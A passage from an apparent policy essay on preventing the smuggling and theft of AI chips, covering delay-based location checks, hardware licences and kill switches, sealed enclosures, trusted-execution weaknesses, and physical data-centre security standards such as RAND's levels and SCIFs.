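That is much better than ordinary 5G, but each approved site would need its own radio cell, run by someone other than the chip's owner. A wired connection to a nearby landmark should be accurate enough in most of South-East Asia. New hardware would be more useful for protecting the chip's secret key.

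Estimates of how long all this would take differ widely. Transformer cites an estimate of six months for a firmware-based system, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives two to four years. The difference may depend on how difficult the system must be to defeat. A bill called the Chip Security Act would require location checks without specifying the method.

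Avellar and Grunewald would have the chip makers run the landmarks, which is convenient because the chip makers hold the records of each chip's public key. But Nvidia makes its money from the customers it would be checking, and the dispute over Megaspeed shows that its counts don't convince everyone. Nvidia could give the public keys to BIS or an independent auditor, which could then run its own landmarks. Sharing the keys is safe because a public key can be used to check a signature but not to forge one.

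Involving more than one organisation would also help if someone took control of a landmark and falsified its times. A chip that answers one Singapore server in 3 milliseconds should answer another server there in about the same time, so a large difference would show that something was wrong.

It is easier to decide how often to check. A yearly check would be little better than an inspection, since a smuggler could have up to a year before anyone noticed. A daily check would reveal within a day that a chip had stopped answering. Checking twenty million chips daily would take only about 230 challenges a second, which a network of servers could easily handle.

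Signal-delay checks don't help with chips that have already disappeared, since a smuggler won't install the update. The simplest approach is to make the check a condition of new sales and ask current owners to enrol their chips. Either way, the verifier needs a register to know which chips should respond.

### What it would cost

Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimate that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 landmarks at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Avellar and Grunewald add less than $1 million for developing the firmware.

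The higher figure comes to $1.25 per chip each year when spread over ten million chips, which each cost tens of thousands of dollars. The total would be a heavy burden for BIS, at nearly a quarter of what the bureau spent enforcing export controls in 2025, but a negligible expense for Nvidia.

These estimates leave out the cost of staff to investigate chips that fail the check. If an investigator costs $200,000 a year and can resolve 200 cases a year, each case costs $1,000, and 12,500 cases would cost as much as the largest landmark network. The scheme's total cost therefore depends mainly on how many checks fail.

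### False alarms

Rajaraman and colleagues set their cut-off so that one honest reply in 1,000 arrives too late. If 100,000 chips each replied once a day, there would be 100 false alarms a day. With ten million chips there would be 10,000, far more than BIS could look into.

The simplest remedy is to send, say, ten challenges and keep the quickest reply, because one fast reply is enough to prove that a chip is close to the landmark. A chip at its declared location then fails only if all ten replies are late. As long as the cut-off is based on geography, this doesn't help a smuggler in China, because even the fastest reply from there is too slow.

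Where the cut-off has to be looser, the landmark can check for repeated misses instead. Rajaraman and colleagues would flag a chip only if it missed at least 9 of its last 1,000 checks. If misses are independent, a chip in its claimed location has about a one-in-a-million chance of being flagged in any run of 1,000. Checks would have to be much more frequent than daily, because 1,000 daily checks take nearly three years. At one a minute, they would take about 17 hours.

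Misses often aren't independent. A damaged undersea cable could delay responses from every chip in a country for weeks. That would be easy to recognise, since a smuggler would not normally move all the chips in several unrelated data centres at once.

### Chips that stay offline

The easiest way to evade the check is to unplug the chip, because a disconnected chip can't respond. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the method offers little help while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap, because smugglers usually divert chips before anyone installs them.

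A deadline for the first reply would narrow it. A rule could require every chip to answer from its declared site within 60 days of delivery, and bar sellers from shipping more to a customer whose earlier chips were overdue. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case could not have met this requirement, because a replica with a real server's serial number has no key to sign a reply with. The deadline might still have come too late, because prosecutors say that many of the servers were sold within about three weeks. A cap on how many chips a new customer may hold before any have answered would deal with that, though it would also slow down honest companies filling a large building.

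Once chips are installed, the delay check detects small thefts much better than an inspector does. An inspector's random sampling would probably miss the loss of two servers from a large site, but if every chip has to respond daily, all sixteen chips in those servers would stop responding at the same time.

A chip might stop responding for an innocent reason, such as a fault. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year, so a thief could take sixteen over several months and report each one as broken. The operator should therefore have to account for every chip that stops responding, by switching it back on, showing it to an inspector or returning the broken part.

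Knowing a chip's location may not help much with a local theft. If a group in Kuala Lumpur stole two servers from a data centre across town and left them connected, the reply times would barely change. A sensible thief would disconnect them anyway. Against terrorists, the daily check that each chip still replies is probably more useful than the distance measurement, which mainly helps detect shipments to China and other distant countries.

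### Stolen keys

If a smuggler copied the secret key out of a chip, a decoy in Malaysia could sign the challenges while the real chip worked in China, and the reply times would look normal. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design its protections to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access to the chip.

Such an attack still needs specialised laboratory equipment. James Petrie, who works on compute security at the Future of Life Institute, told Mulligan that the key is very small and sits on the chip, so it is hard to extract. Each chip has a different key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the work for every one. A state could probably do this, and might think it worthwhile for a few hundred chips. A small group is much less likely to have the equipment or the skill.

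Avellar and Grunewald describe a spot check that would expose a decoy. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. An owner who had only the key would have no genuine chip to send. Because it only samples the chips, the check would work well against a large fraud but poorly against a small one.

Tee and Happel would replace the key with a "fingerprint" that depends on tiny manufacturing differences between chips. Their program makes different parts of a chip race to update a shared counter and records the order in which they reach it. The order varies from chip to chip. A new starting number changes the race each time, so an old answer can't be reused. In a test on 24 H200s, the program matched a single run to the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time, and the better of two runs was right every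 time.

Those figures are for identifying a chip, not locating it. Telling millions of chips apart would be much harder than telling 24 apart. Tee and Happel say they still need to find out whether a fingerprint stays the same as a chip ages or changes temperature.

Timing is also a problem because each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which the landmark must subtract to work out the distance. An operator who made the chip run 1 per cent faster would save 29 milliseconds, which is more than a signal needs to travel from Singapore to southern China and back. For now the fingerprint would be more useful as an occasional test for decoys, alongside a key that responds quickly.

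### Does the check make chips less secure?

Any software that runs on every server and communicates with an outside company gives attackers a new target. China's internet regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could serve as "backdoors" that let Americans into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. American critics have compared the idea to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government proposal for telephone encryption that officials could unlock.

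Supporters reply that the check needs very little information. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, another think tank, told Mulligan that it would reveal nothing about what a customer does with a chip, "not even where exactly the chip is". The landmark sends a random number and gets back a signature, so the check doesn't require access to the customer's data. This makes the comparison with the Clipper Chip weak, because the purpose of that proposal was to let officials read people's messages.

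This reply works better for a minimal check than for Fleet Intelligence, which collects much more data than it needs to locate a chip. An outsider could use readings of power use and activity to work out when a company was training a large model. Customers can inspect the agent's code, but they have to trust Nvidia with the data it receives. A break-in at Nvidia could expose many customers' records at once, including their chips' locations.

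A separate program that only signs challenges would avoid most of these risks. It would be short enough for outside experts to examine thoroughly, and could give officials a yes or no on whether the chip is in the approved country. It could still contain mistakes, and Nvidia would have to supply the update that added it to a chip's firmware. But customers already install Nvidia's firmware, so an attacker who took over its updates could do far more harm than finding out which country a chip was in.

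## Making chips refuse unauthorised use

A location check can show that a chip has moved or stopped replying, but it doesn't stop anyone from using the chip. Stronger measures would stop the chip from working without authorisation. An "off" command is not enough, because a thief can block it by keeping the chip offline. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore recommends a "deadman's switch", which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission to run.

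### How a renewable licence works

The permission would be a licence, a short digital message unrelated to an export licence. A licensor, such as a regulator or the chip maker, would sign each licence with a secret key. The chip would hold the matching public key in memory that its owner can't change.

The checks start when someone switches the chip on. "Secure boot", which Nvidia's H100 already has, stops the chip from loading firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed. Without it, an owner could install firmware that skips the licence check.

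*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes how a chip would check a new licence. Suppose chip number 4711 has used twelve licences, and the licensor signs a new one that reads "chip 4711, licence 13, 10²¹ operations". The chip checks the signature, so the owner can't forge a licence. It checks that the licence names chip 4711, so the same licence can't unlock other chips. It also checks that 13 is higher than the last number it accepted, so nobody can reuse an old licence. It then adds 10²¹ to a counter, which falls as the chip works. At a realistic 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day, an H100 would use up the licence in about 29 days.

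A real system might count something simpler than operations. Petrie's earlier firmware design counts clock cycles, the chip's internal ticks, because they are easy to track and hard to tamper with. Intel already sells similar licences through Intel On Demand, a scheme in which customers pay to unlock features of a processor they own.

When the counter reaches zero, the chip can stop or slow down. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal from RAND, a research organisation, to slow unlicensed chips to 1 per cent of their normal performance. That would ruin a large training run, since 10,000 chips would do the work of 100. It would be less effective against a small group that wants advice from a finished model. A model that normally writes 50 words a second would still write about 43,000 words a day, so the chip would have to stop completely to block such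 a group.

The length of a licence also matters, because a thief can use whatever operations remain on a chip's counter. If someone stole 10,000 chips that were on average halfway through monthly licences, the chips could still do 5 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly enough to train Kimi K2.5. With weekly licences, the chips could do about a fifth of that training run. A thief with sixteen H200s on monthly licences could run Kimi K3 for about two weeks.

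Petrie's newer design deals with this by setting the allowance to zero whenever the power comes on. A thief who unplugs a chip to carry it away needs a new licence before using it. But an honest operator also needs new licences after every power cut.

### Tying licences to places and clusters

Licences alone would not stop smuggling, because requests and licences are ordinary data. A front company in Malaysia could relay them between the licensor and chips in China, and the licensor would keep renewing the licences as long as the company looked respectable.

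Geofencing closes this gap by making each renewal depend on a timed location check. The chip could also enforce the rule itself, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes. The front company would then need a decoy with a copy of each chip's secret key, which is much harder than forwarding messages.

Another possible rule would limit which chips can work together. Since training depends on fast links, a chip that communicates at full speed only with an approved group can't easily join a large cluster. According to Ansari, BIS raised the idea of capping traffic with chips outside the group at 1 gigabyte a second. An H100's fast links carry up to 900 gigabytes a second.

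The cap would do little against someone who runs a finished model on a single server. It is also becoming less useful against training, because start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Ansari found no published analysis of what cap would stop the largest training runs without also blocking ordinary scientific computing. A cap might still slow down a rogue state, since the models start-ups have trained this way are small compared with Kimi K3, but it is a poor reason to redesign a chip.

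### Thousands of switches on one chip

If one piece of firmware enforces the licence, an attacker has to defeat only that piece. Petrie would instead scatter thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each controls a simple circuit that the chip needs, such as one that adds numbers or routes data, so the chip's results would be wrong if even a few blocks shut down.

Each block generates a random number and sends it to the licensor, probably through the chip's owner. The licensor returns a signature valid only for that number. The block checks the signature and tops up its allowance, which falls by one with each operation it permits. An attacker normally needs only one success, but here would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

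The blocks should be small. Petrie estimates that each needs about 40,000 transistors, mostly for checking signatures. Ten thousand of them would need 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari doubts that 40,000 is enough once designers add protection against attackers who measure or disturb the circuit. Even if each block needed ten times as many, 1,000 blocks would use the same 0.5 per cent of the chip's transistors.

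These are calculations, and Ansari notes that nobody has manufactured the design or tested it against physical attacks. Petrie acknowledges that the blocks could complicate a chip's layout and that a faulty block could stop lawful work.

The design is meant to stop a secret project with a $1 billion budget from unlocking 10,000 chips or more. If an attack had to be repeated on every chip and cost $50,000 each time, unlocking 10,000 chips would cost $500 million, but unlocking sixteen would cost only $800,000. Even if a small group could afford that, it would probably lack the skill.

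An attacker might do better to target the licensor. A block stores only a public key, so it contains no secret to steal, but anyone who obtained the licensor's secret key could license every chip with the matching public key. Petrie would build the public key into the circuit itself, so nobody could replace it on chips already sold. To limit the damage, he suggests using different keys for different batches of chips and requiring several organisations to approve each licence.

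Keeping no secret in the blocks has another drawback. A random number doesn't show which chip produced it, so the licensor would still need the chip's ordinary identity key to know which chip sent the request.

### Sealed enclosures and FlexHEG

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, would put an AI chip in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called a guarantee processor, that monitors what goes in and out. This processor could confirm that a training run stayed below an agreed size without revealing the model or the data. It could also enforce rules, such as requiring a licence for large runs. Its design would be open to inspection so a government could check for hidden controls.

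A tamper-evident enclosure shows an inspector that someone has opened it, like the seals on containers of nuclear material. A tamper-responding enclosure has sensors, such as a fine mesh of wires whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it. If the sensors detect a break-in, the enclosure erases the chip's keys or permanently disables the chip. It needs a battery so that an attacker can't disable it by cutting the power first.

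*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes the practical problems of sealing chips in an enclosure. The newest chips give off as much as 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid has to pass through an enclosure that is meant to be sealed. Sealing also makes repairs difficult. At the 0.45 per cent annual replacement rate recorded at an American supercomputing centre, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a 28 per cent chance of at least one failure a year. The operator would have to open the rack, leave the broken chip in place or pay for spares at the start.

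False alarms could be worse. If one chip in 10,000 destroyed itself by mistake each year, owners of ten million chips would lose 1,000 a year, worth tens of millions of dollars. That is a tiny share of the total value, but few operators would welcome a component designed to destroy their chips.

The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* called for enclosures that could withstand tampering by states. Petrie and Aarne now think states can probably defeat the best enclosures available, though they can't say how much this would cost per chip. FlexHEG's designers have also dropped their original hope of fully automatic compliance checks. Ansari says they consider such checks unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see them as violating their sovereignty.

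Even with a perfect enclosure, a guarantee processor could not detect a user's intentions. It might detect that a model is searching software for weaknesses, but not whether the user means to fix them or exploit them.

IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that the extra hardware is worth having because purely mathematical proofs of what a chip has computed still take far too much computation to be practical for AI. That is a good reason to fund prototypes, especially for agreements between rival states. But a guarantee processor does much more than is needed to keep chips from terrorists.

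### How ready the measures are

In April 2026 Ansari rated twenty proposals for governing AI through hardware on a four-point scale. He collected them from papers published since 2022, merged those that overlapped and chose the lower rating where sources disagreed. The table lists the main proposals and separates those in which the chip itself blocks unauthorised use.

| Rating | Meaning | Tracking, inspection and outside limits | Refusal by the chip |
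|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A product or working prototype exists | Inspections, export controls, cloud companies' records, power monitoring | None |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Chip registries, software location checks, limits on cluster size | None |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but has no working prototype | Tamper-resistant counting of operations, FlexHEG reports | Hardware licences, off-switches, remote disablement |
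| Speculative | Only a concept | None | Built-in networking limits, training runs that several parties must approve |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and he notes that chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead in private. The "Requires R&D" rating seems harsh for a simple firmware licence, since Intel sells something similar, but it is fair for a licence that has to withstand attacks by an owner with a laboratory.

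Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms to block unauthorised use would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread. Petrie and Aarne expect chips with built-in protection to take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in leading AI work. The agreement between these estimates is weak evidence that they are right, because Onni Aarne contributed to both.

*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (July 2026) also describes enforcement mechanisms as mostly policy proposals, though it takes this from earlier reviews. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues instead that the main obstacle is adoption rather than feasibility. That may be true of firmware licences, which mostly reuse existing chip features, but it is hard to accept for tamper-proof enclosures because their own designers expect states to break them.

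### Locks already on the market

For decades, companies have sold devices designed to resist attacks by their owners or by thieves. How well the protection works depends heavily on who the attackers are and how much they stand to gain.

Apple's Activation Lock, introduced in 2013, is the most encouraging example. A stolen iPhone won't work after a reset unless Apple's servers approve it, and iPhone thefts fell in San Francisco and London soon afterwards. The lock worked well against street thieves, though many learned to sell the phones for parts or trick owners into unlocking them. In 2019 a researcher published a flaw in the start-up code of models launched between 2011 and 2017. Apple couldn't fix the flaw with an update, and people used it to get round the lock on some of those phones.

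Game consoles face more determined attackers, because many owners want to run copied games and hobbyists enjoy the challenge. Hackers broke the security of Microsoft's first Xbox about half a year after its launch in 2001. Sony's PlayStation 3 remained secure for about four years, until hackers found that Sony had made a basic mistake with its digital signatures. The Nintendo Switch went on sale in March 2017, and by April 2018 researchers had published a flaw in the start-up code of its Nvidia-designed processor. Nintendo could fix the flaw only in new consoles. Microsoft designed the Xbox One on the assumption that the owner would be the attacker, and there was no comparable public break for more than ten years.

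Payment terminals have to protect customers' card details from criminals, including dishonest shop staff. In 2008, two years after British shops switched fully to PINs, researchers at Cambridge University showed that they could defeat two widely used, certified terminals with simple equipment.

Hardware security modules, the sealed devices in which banks keep their most important cryptographic keys, are the closest match to a FlexHEG enclosure. IBM's 4758 earned the highest rating in the US government's FIPS 140 standard in 1998. Three years later two Cambridge researchers extracted keys through a flaw in its software, without opening the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne found four top-rated devices on sale that nobody has publicly broken, but they doubt these would stop a state.

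The danger for AI chips is a flaw like the one in the Switch: once one skilled team finds it, everyone else can use it. An AI chip costs about a hundred times as much as a console, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips could afford to pay that team very well. A lock that lasts four years would still be useful against a rival at the frontier of AI, but less useful against someone who only wants to run a downloaded model.

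### When the owner is the attacker

Much of the existing security on AI servers depends on a "trusted execution environment", a protected area of a processor that even the machine's operator is not meant to read or change. The environment can also sign a statement of which software it is running. Cloud companies use these environments to reassure customers that cloud staff can't read their data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how Nvidia now extends this protection to several linked chips, a feature that Ansari's review had listed as missing.

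In October 2025 researchers announced that, with physical access to a server, they could extract secrets from these protected areas on current Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek quotes them as saying that the attack also breaks the identity and software checks on Nvidia's AI chips, because those checks rely on the server's main processor. A dishonest operator could therefore make false claims about a server without copying the secret key inside its Nvidia chip.

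Neither AMD nor Intel promised a fix. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the product isn't meant to stop physical attacks and that AMD plans no mitigations. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also calls such attacks out of scope. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's system, explains that the design trusts whoever hosts the machine not to attack it physically. That is reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, but the design doesn't help when the host is a smuggler.

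The results from 2026 are no better. In May, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reported using software alone to extract a root secret, from which a chip derives its other keys, from an older AMD server processor. Software attacks are more worrying than laboratory ones because they are easier to repeat on many machines. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for robust hardware fixes is unrealistic, and notes that tightly guarded data centres are harder to attack in this way. The protection therefore works best where chips are least likely to go missing.

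Licences are less vulnerable than signed statements because a chip needs only the licensor's public key to check one. An attacker gains nothing by reading that key and has to change how the chip behaves instead. Officials can reasonably accept a signed statement from a well-guarded site that they also inspect, but they should not accept one as proof that a suspected smuggler is innocent.

### The dispute over kill switches

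Detection is useful only if someone can act on it. Investigators traced the rack of 72 Nvidia chips in Shanghai to its first buyer, but American officials can't enter the building and seize the rack. If the chips had needed monthly licences, the licensor could have refused the next renewal and the rack would have stopped working within weeks.

The bigger benefit might be that smuggled chips would lose most of their value. Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and stays useful for 60 months, so each month of use is worth $500. If smuggled chips stopped working after two months on average, a well-informed buyer would pay about $1,000 for one. That would destroy the smuggler's profit without anyone having to catch him or collect a fine, a big advantage over the present system. It would work only if the licensor found most diverted chips quickly and the lock was hard to break.

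Nvidia, which has publicly refused to build kill switches, and other critics argue that such a control would itself be dangerous. An enemy could disable the chips by shutting down the licensor, without bombing any data centres. With monthly licences that expire on different days, about 3 per cent of the chips would stop each day, and after a month none would work. Petrie proposes backup copies of the keys and emergency delivery by satellite or by hand. These precautions should be enough if a cable breaks, but they might fail in a war.

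A government could also abuse the switch. Chinese officials already suspect that American chips contain one, and an ally might fear losing its computing power during a trade dispute. FlexHEG's designers would reduce this risk by requiring several states to approve any rule. With a deadman's switch, however, refusing to sign a licence switches chips off. If five states share control and all must sign, any one of them can shut down everyone's chips, but if one signature is enough, any one can keep a friendly state's smuggled chips running. Requiring three signatures prevents both problems unless three states act together.

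A FlexHEG that only verifies claims would not give anyone this power, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that it would give states no new means of coercion. But it also would not stop the Shanghai rack from running.

A limited switch seems easier to defend than a universal one. Governments could require licences only for chips exported to places with a record of diversion, and exempt data centres that accept regular inspections. An attack on the licensor would then stop only a small part of the world's computing power. With either kind of switch, the millions of chips already sold without one would keep working, so a rogue actor could look for those instead.

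Congress is currently moving towards requiring detection. The Chip Security Act would require location checks and make chip makers tell the government if they suspect that advanced chips have reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. The reported duties do not include disabling chips. Senator Tim Scott agreed on 3 December 2026 to include the Act in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

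## Protecting the data centre itself

No AI chip on sale stops working if it is stolen, so for now data centres have to prevent theft. A secure data centre should stop people from stealing or tampering with chips, staff from misusing them, and intruders from taking them over through the network. Ideally it would also survive an attack.

Burglary is the easiest of these to prevent. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, and guards can watch the few doors it fits through. A single chip module fits in a rucksack, so the guards also have to check bags. Keeping two guards on duty round the clock takes about ten people. At $80,000 each, they would cost $800,000 a year. That is less than 0.3 per cent of the value of 10,000 chips, which is $300 million at $30,000 each.

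A university with two servers will probably rely on a locked room, because guards would cost more per year than its sixteen chips are worth. A group that needs only two servers would therefore find it easier to break in there than at an Amazon data centre. Governments could require small owners to keep their chips in a guarded building shared with other owners.

### Standards already in use

Large commercial data centres usually have fences, cameras, badge readers and "mantraps", small lobbies whose second door opens only after the first has closed. Customers rarely inspect these themselves and instead rely on reports such as SOC 2, in which an outside auditor checks whether a company follows the controls it has described. These reports reassure customers about their data, but the auditor doesn't certify that every chip is still in its rack.

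American federal agencies buy cloud services through a programme called FedRAMP. Its strictest level, High, has more than 400 controls, and independent assessors test them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all have services that meet it, but they run these mostly from data centres in the United States, so their success is little evidence that a neocloud in Malaysia could do the same.

The rules for secret intelligence are stricter. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *ICD 705* requires people to handle the most sensitive kind in an accredited room, known as a SCIF. *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, from the Society of American Military Engineers, describes walls that run from the floor slab to the slab above. Builders paint them even above the ceiling panels, so that any hole will show. Someone must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if papers are lying in the open,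 or within 15 if they are in approved safes.

The requirements also depend on location. Under the accompanying standard, *ICS 705-1*, a SCIF in the United States can have lighter walls and a slower alarm response if it sits inside another layer of security, such as a guarded building. A SCIF abroad must have that extra layer because the threat is greater. The same reasoning would apply to AI chips in the Gulf or South-East Asia.

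Much of the expense of a SCIF goes on preventing eavesdropping. Mondaq's *Leasing SCIF Space* reports that newer rules require radio shielding in the structure itself, so many existing SCIFs would need a complete rebuild. Shielding doesn't stop anyone from removing a server, so an owner who only wants to protect chips could copy the walls, alarms and mantraps and leave out the shielding.

### RAND's five levels

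*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop. The researchers interviewed 32 people from AI companies, government and the security industry. The table gives the physical measures and the number of independent security layers that each level adds.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Physical measures | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
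| SL1 | Amateurs | Those of an ordinary cloud data centre | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guards, authorised entry only, visitor logs | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorists, disgruntled staff | Guards or locks at all times, frequent sweeps for intruders and planted devices | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | More guards, a log of all access, no personal devices near the machines | 4 |
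| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone, rigorous device inspections | 8 |

If an attacker had an even chance of getting past each layer of security, he would get through two layers 25 per cent of the time, four layers 6 per cent and eight layers 0.4 per cent. This holds only if the layers are independent, but a trusted employee with the right badge and password might pass several at once.

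RAND designed the levels to stop people from stealing model weights, which is harder than stopping them from stealing chips. A thief can copy weights without removing anything, so the theft is harder to notice than a missing chip.

The experts agreed about the lower security levels but disagreed sharply about the higher ones. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a great power's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible".

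Some evidence suggests that developers had not met even basic security requirements. SL2 requires them to keep weights on servers and off local devices, but Lisa Thiergart, who works on the highest security level, said in a talk called *Security* that weights were sometimes still on researchers' laptops.

### Work on the highest level

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach the top security level, SL5, by 2028 or 2029. Its first draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), covers the things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and new chip features. Once these are in place, a developer should be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

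The draft assumes an attacker with about 1,000 people, up to $1 billion and methods years ahead of public knowledge. It requires all machines that can reach the protected models to be in windowless rooms built to the rules for SCIFs. Only people with the highest clearance may enter unescorted, and always in pairs. Repairs should be workable under these rules, because at the 0.45 per cent replacement rate from the American supercomputing centre, a site with 100,000 chips would replace 450 a year, or a little more than one a day.

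The network has no connection to the internet, and the most sensitive models are kept in separate "weight enclaves" with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. Stealing a model the size of Kimi K3 would take about 19 minutes over an ordinary 10-gigabit link, but 130 days if the limit were 1 megabit a second. However, developers who want to train one model across several sites might have to carry encrypted drives between them.

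Some of what the standard requires doesn't exist yet. Thiergart and colleagues note that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor to isolate their memory. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. RAND has extended its five security levels to algorithmic insights, which are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads.

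### Why the 2025 paper stops short of SL5

In March 2025, Hendrycks set a target of SL3 or SL4 and called security against states a daunting task. The target follows from his choice of adversary, since RAND's definition of SL3 explicitly includes well-resourced terrorist organisations. Protection against great powers would also drive away Chinese nationals, who Hendrycks and colleagues say make up at least a tenth of researchers at most American AI companies. The remaining staff would have to move somewhere isolated.

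Their other reason is that deterrence between great powers, as the paper describes it, depends on each being able to sabotage the other's AI projects. A data centre that no rival could enter or destroy would undermine that deterrence, and even rumours of one might provoke an attack. The paper therefore calls for states to agree not to fortify their data centres in this way.

Thiergart and colleagues would reply that states will try very hard to steal what a developer close to automating AI research has. That is a serious argument for protecting the developer's weights and research to SL5, but a weaker one for protecting its chips to that level, because a great power can buy chips through front companies instead of breaking into a guarded building. For compute security alone, SL3 with some measures from SL4 looks about right.

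### Approving a building

All these standards assume the owner is honest, which is a drawback for compute security. If the owner is the smuggler, he controls the guards, so someone outside the company has to check.

BIS tried to provide this in October 2024 by extending its "validated end-user" programme to data centres. Once a data centre is approved, exporters can send it chips without a separate licence each time. The rule (Federal Register, 2024) covers every country where such chips need a licence, except those under an American arms embargo, such as China.

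An applicant has to describe its guards, access rules, cybersecurity and suppliers, list its current and potential customers, and agree to visits by American officials. The host government has to give assurances that the technology will be safe. After approval, the data centre can't pass chips to anyone else in the country and can move them only to another approved site of its own. Every six months it must report what chips it holds, when they arrived, who received them, and who uses them and for what.

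This inventory is much closer to what compute security needs than SOC 2 or a SCIF, because it covers the chips themselves. Its weak point is the six-month gap between reports. If an operator sold some of its chips on 2 January, the first report covering that date wouldn't be due until 15 July. The operator would also write that report itself. The inventory would be far more useful if BIS compared it with daily signed replies from the chips.

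BIS expected only ten applications and estimated that the paperwork for each would take 29.4 minutes. That might be enough time to fill in a form, but hardly enough to write a cybersecurity plan or hire guards. A January 2025 rule, which the Trump administration withdrew that May, would have added two broader types of approval. *New BIS License Types C76* (2025) calls them "universal" and "national" validated end users, and says that a universal end user would need only one authorisation for its data centres. Applicants would have had to meet standards equivalent to FedRAMP High.

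### The terms of the Gulf deals

Since withdrawing that rule, the United States has negotiated security country by country. The Gulf states matter most because they are building on a large scale. In May 2025, the United Arab Emirates announced a campus that could eventually use 5 gigawatts. The first planned gigawatt could power about 780,000 H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling.

Before the 2025 deal, G42, an Emirati AI company, made the best-known concession by agreeing to remove Chinese equipment, such as Huawei's, from its systems. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024 under an agreement that gave the American and Emirati governments security assurances. In the 2025 deal, the Emirates promised to align its rules against diversion with America's, and Washington said American companies would run the data centres. That November, the Commerce Department approved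 the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips each to G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned company. It said both had to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements" but did not publish them.

Outsiders could see G42 make a real sacrifice by removing Huawei's equipment in return for American technology. Secret terms are harder to believe, because nobody outside the governments and companies can tell whether "rigorous" means a monthly count by American officials or a spreadsheet from the operator. Publishing the inspection schedule and the number of chips counted would reveal little to a thief and make the claim of rigour much easier to believe.

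An American operator has a lot to lose from smuggling, because it depends on the US government for more chips and does most of its business outside the host country. But it couldn't stop the host government's soldiers from seizing the building, even with physical security such as mantraps. The main protections against seizure are that the host wants to keep receiving chips and that a seized cluster would soon need American parts and software.

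### Cameras, seals and a full count

An inspector who visits once a year needs a way to know what happened between visits. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest tamper-evident cameras, which nuclear inspectors already use. Such a camera sits in a sealed case and uses a secret key to sign each picture together with the time and a running number. If someone replaces the feed with old footage, the numbers or times will be wrong, and if someone opens the case, the seal will show it.

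A camera on the racks shows only the outside of a server, and the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly had convincing dummies. Cameras would probably work better pointed at the doors. A server has to leave through a door even if a dummy replaces it, and a site needs only a few cameras to cover its doors. Door cameras would also reveal less about the customers' work.

Seals on the racks would help inspectors detect the theft of single chips, which a thief can hide. An electronic seal records each time someone opens the rack. A site with 10,000 chips that replaces 45 a year should have about one opening a week for broken chips, plus openings for other repairs. If the seals record 80 openings and the maintenance log accounts for only 50, the inspector can ask about the other 30.

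The inspector can then draw up the same balance as for nuclear material, except that for chips the totals should match exactly. If the chips send signed replies, the count could take minutes instead of days.

All of this applies only to declared sites. Large undeclared sites are hard to hide because their substations, heavy power lines, rows of cooling equipment and hundreds of builders can be seen from above or show up in a utility's records. A small site can look like an ordinary factory in satellite images. The electricity company would be more likely to notice it, because AI chips can draw steady power all night, when most factories use less.

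### Drones over the Gulf

A guarded data centre is still a fixed target. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres during Iran's war with the United States and Israel. Amazon said that two in the United Arab Emirates were "directly struck" and that a drone landed near a third in Bahrain (Fortune, *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services*, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the outages affected banking and payments.

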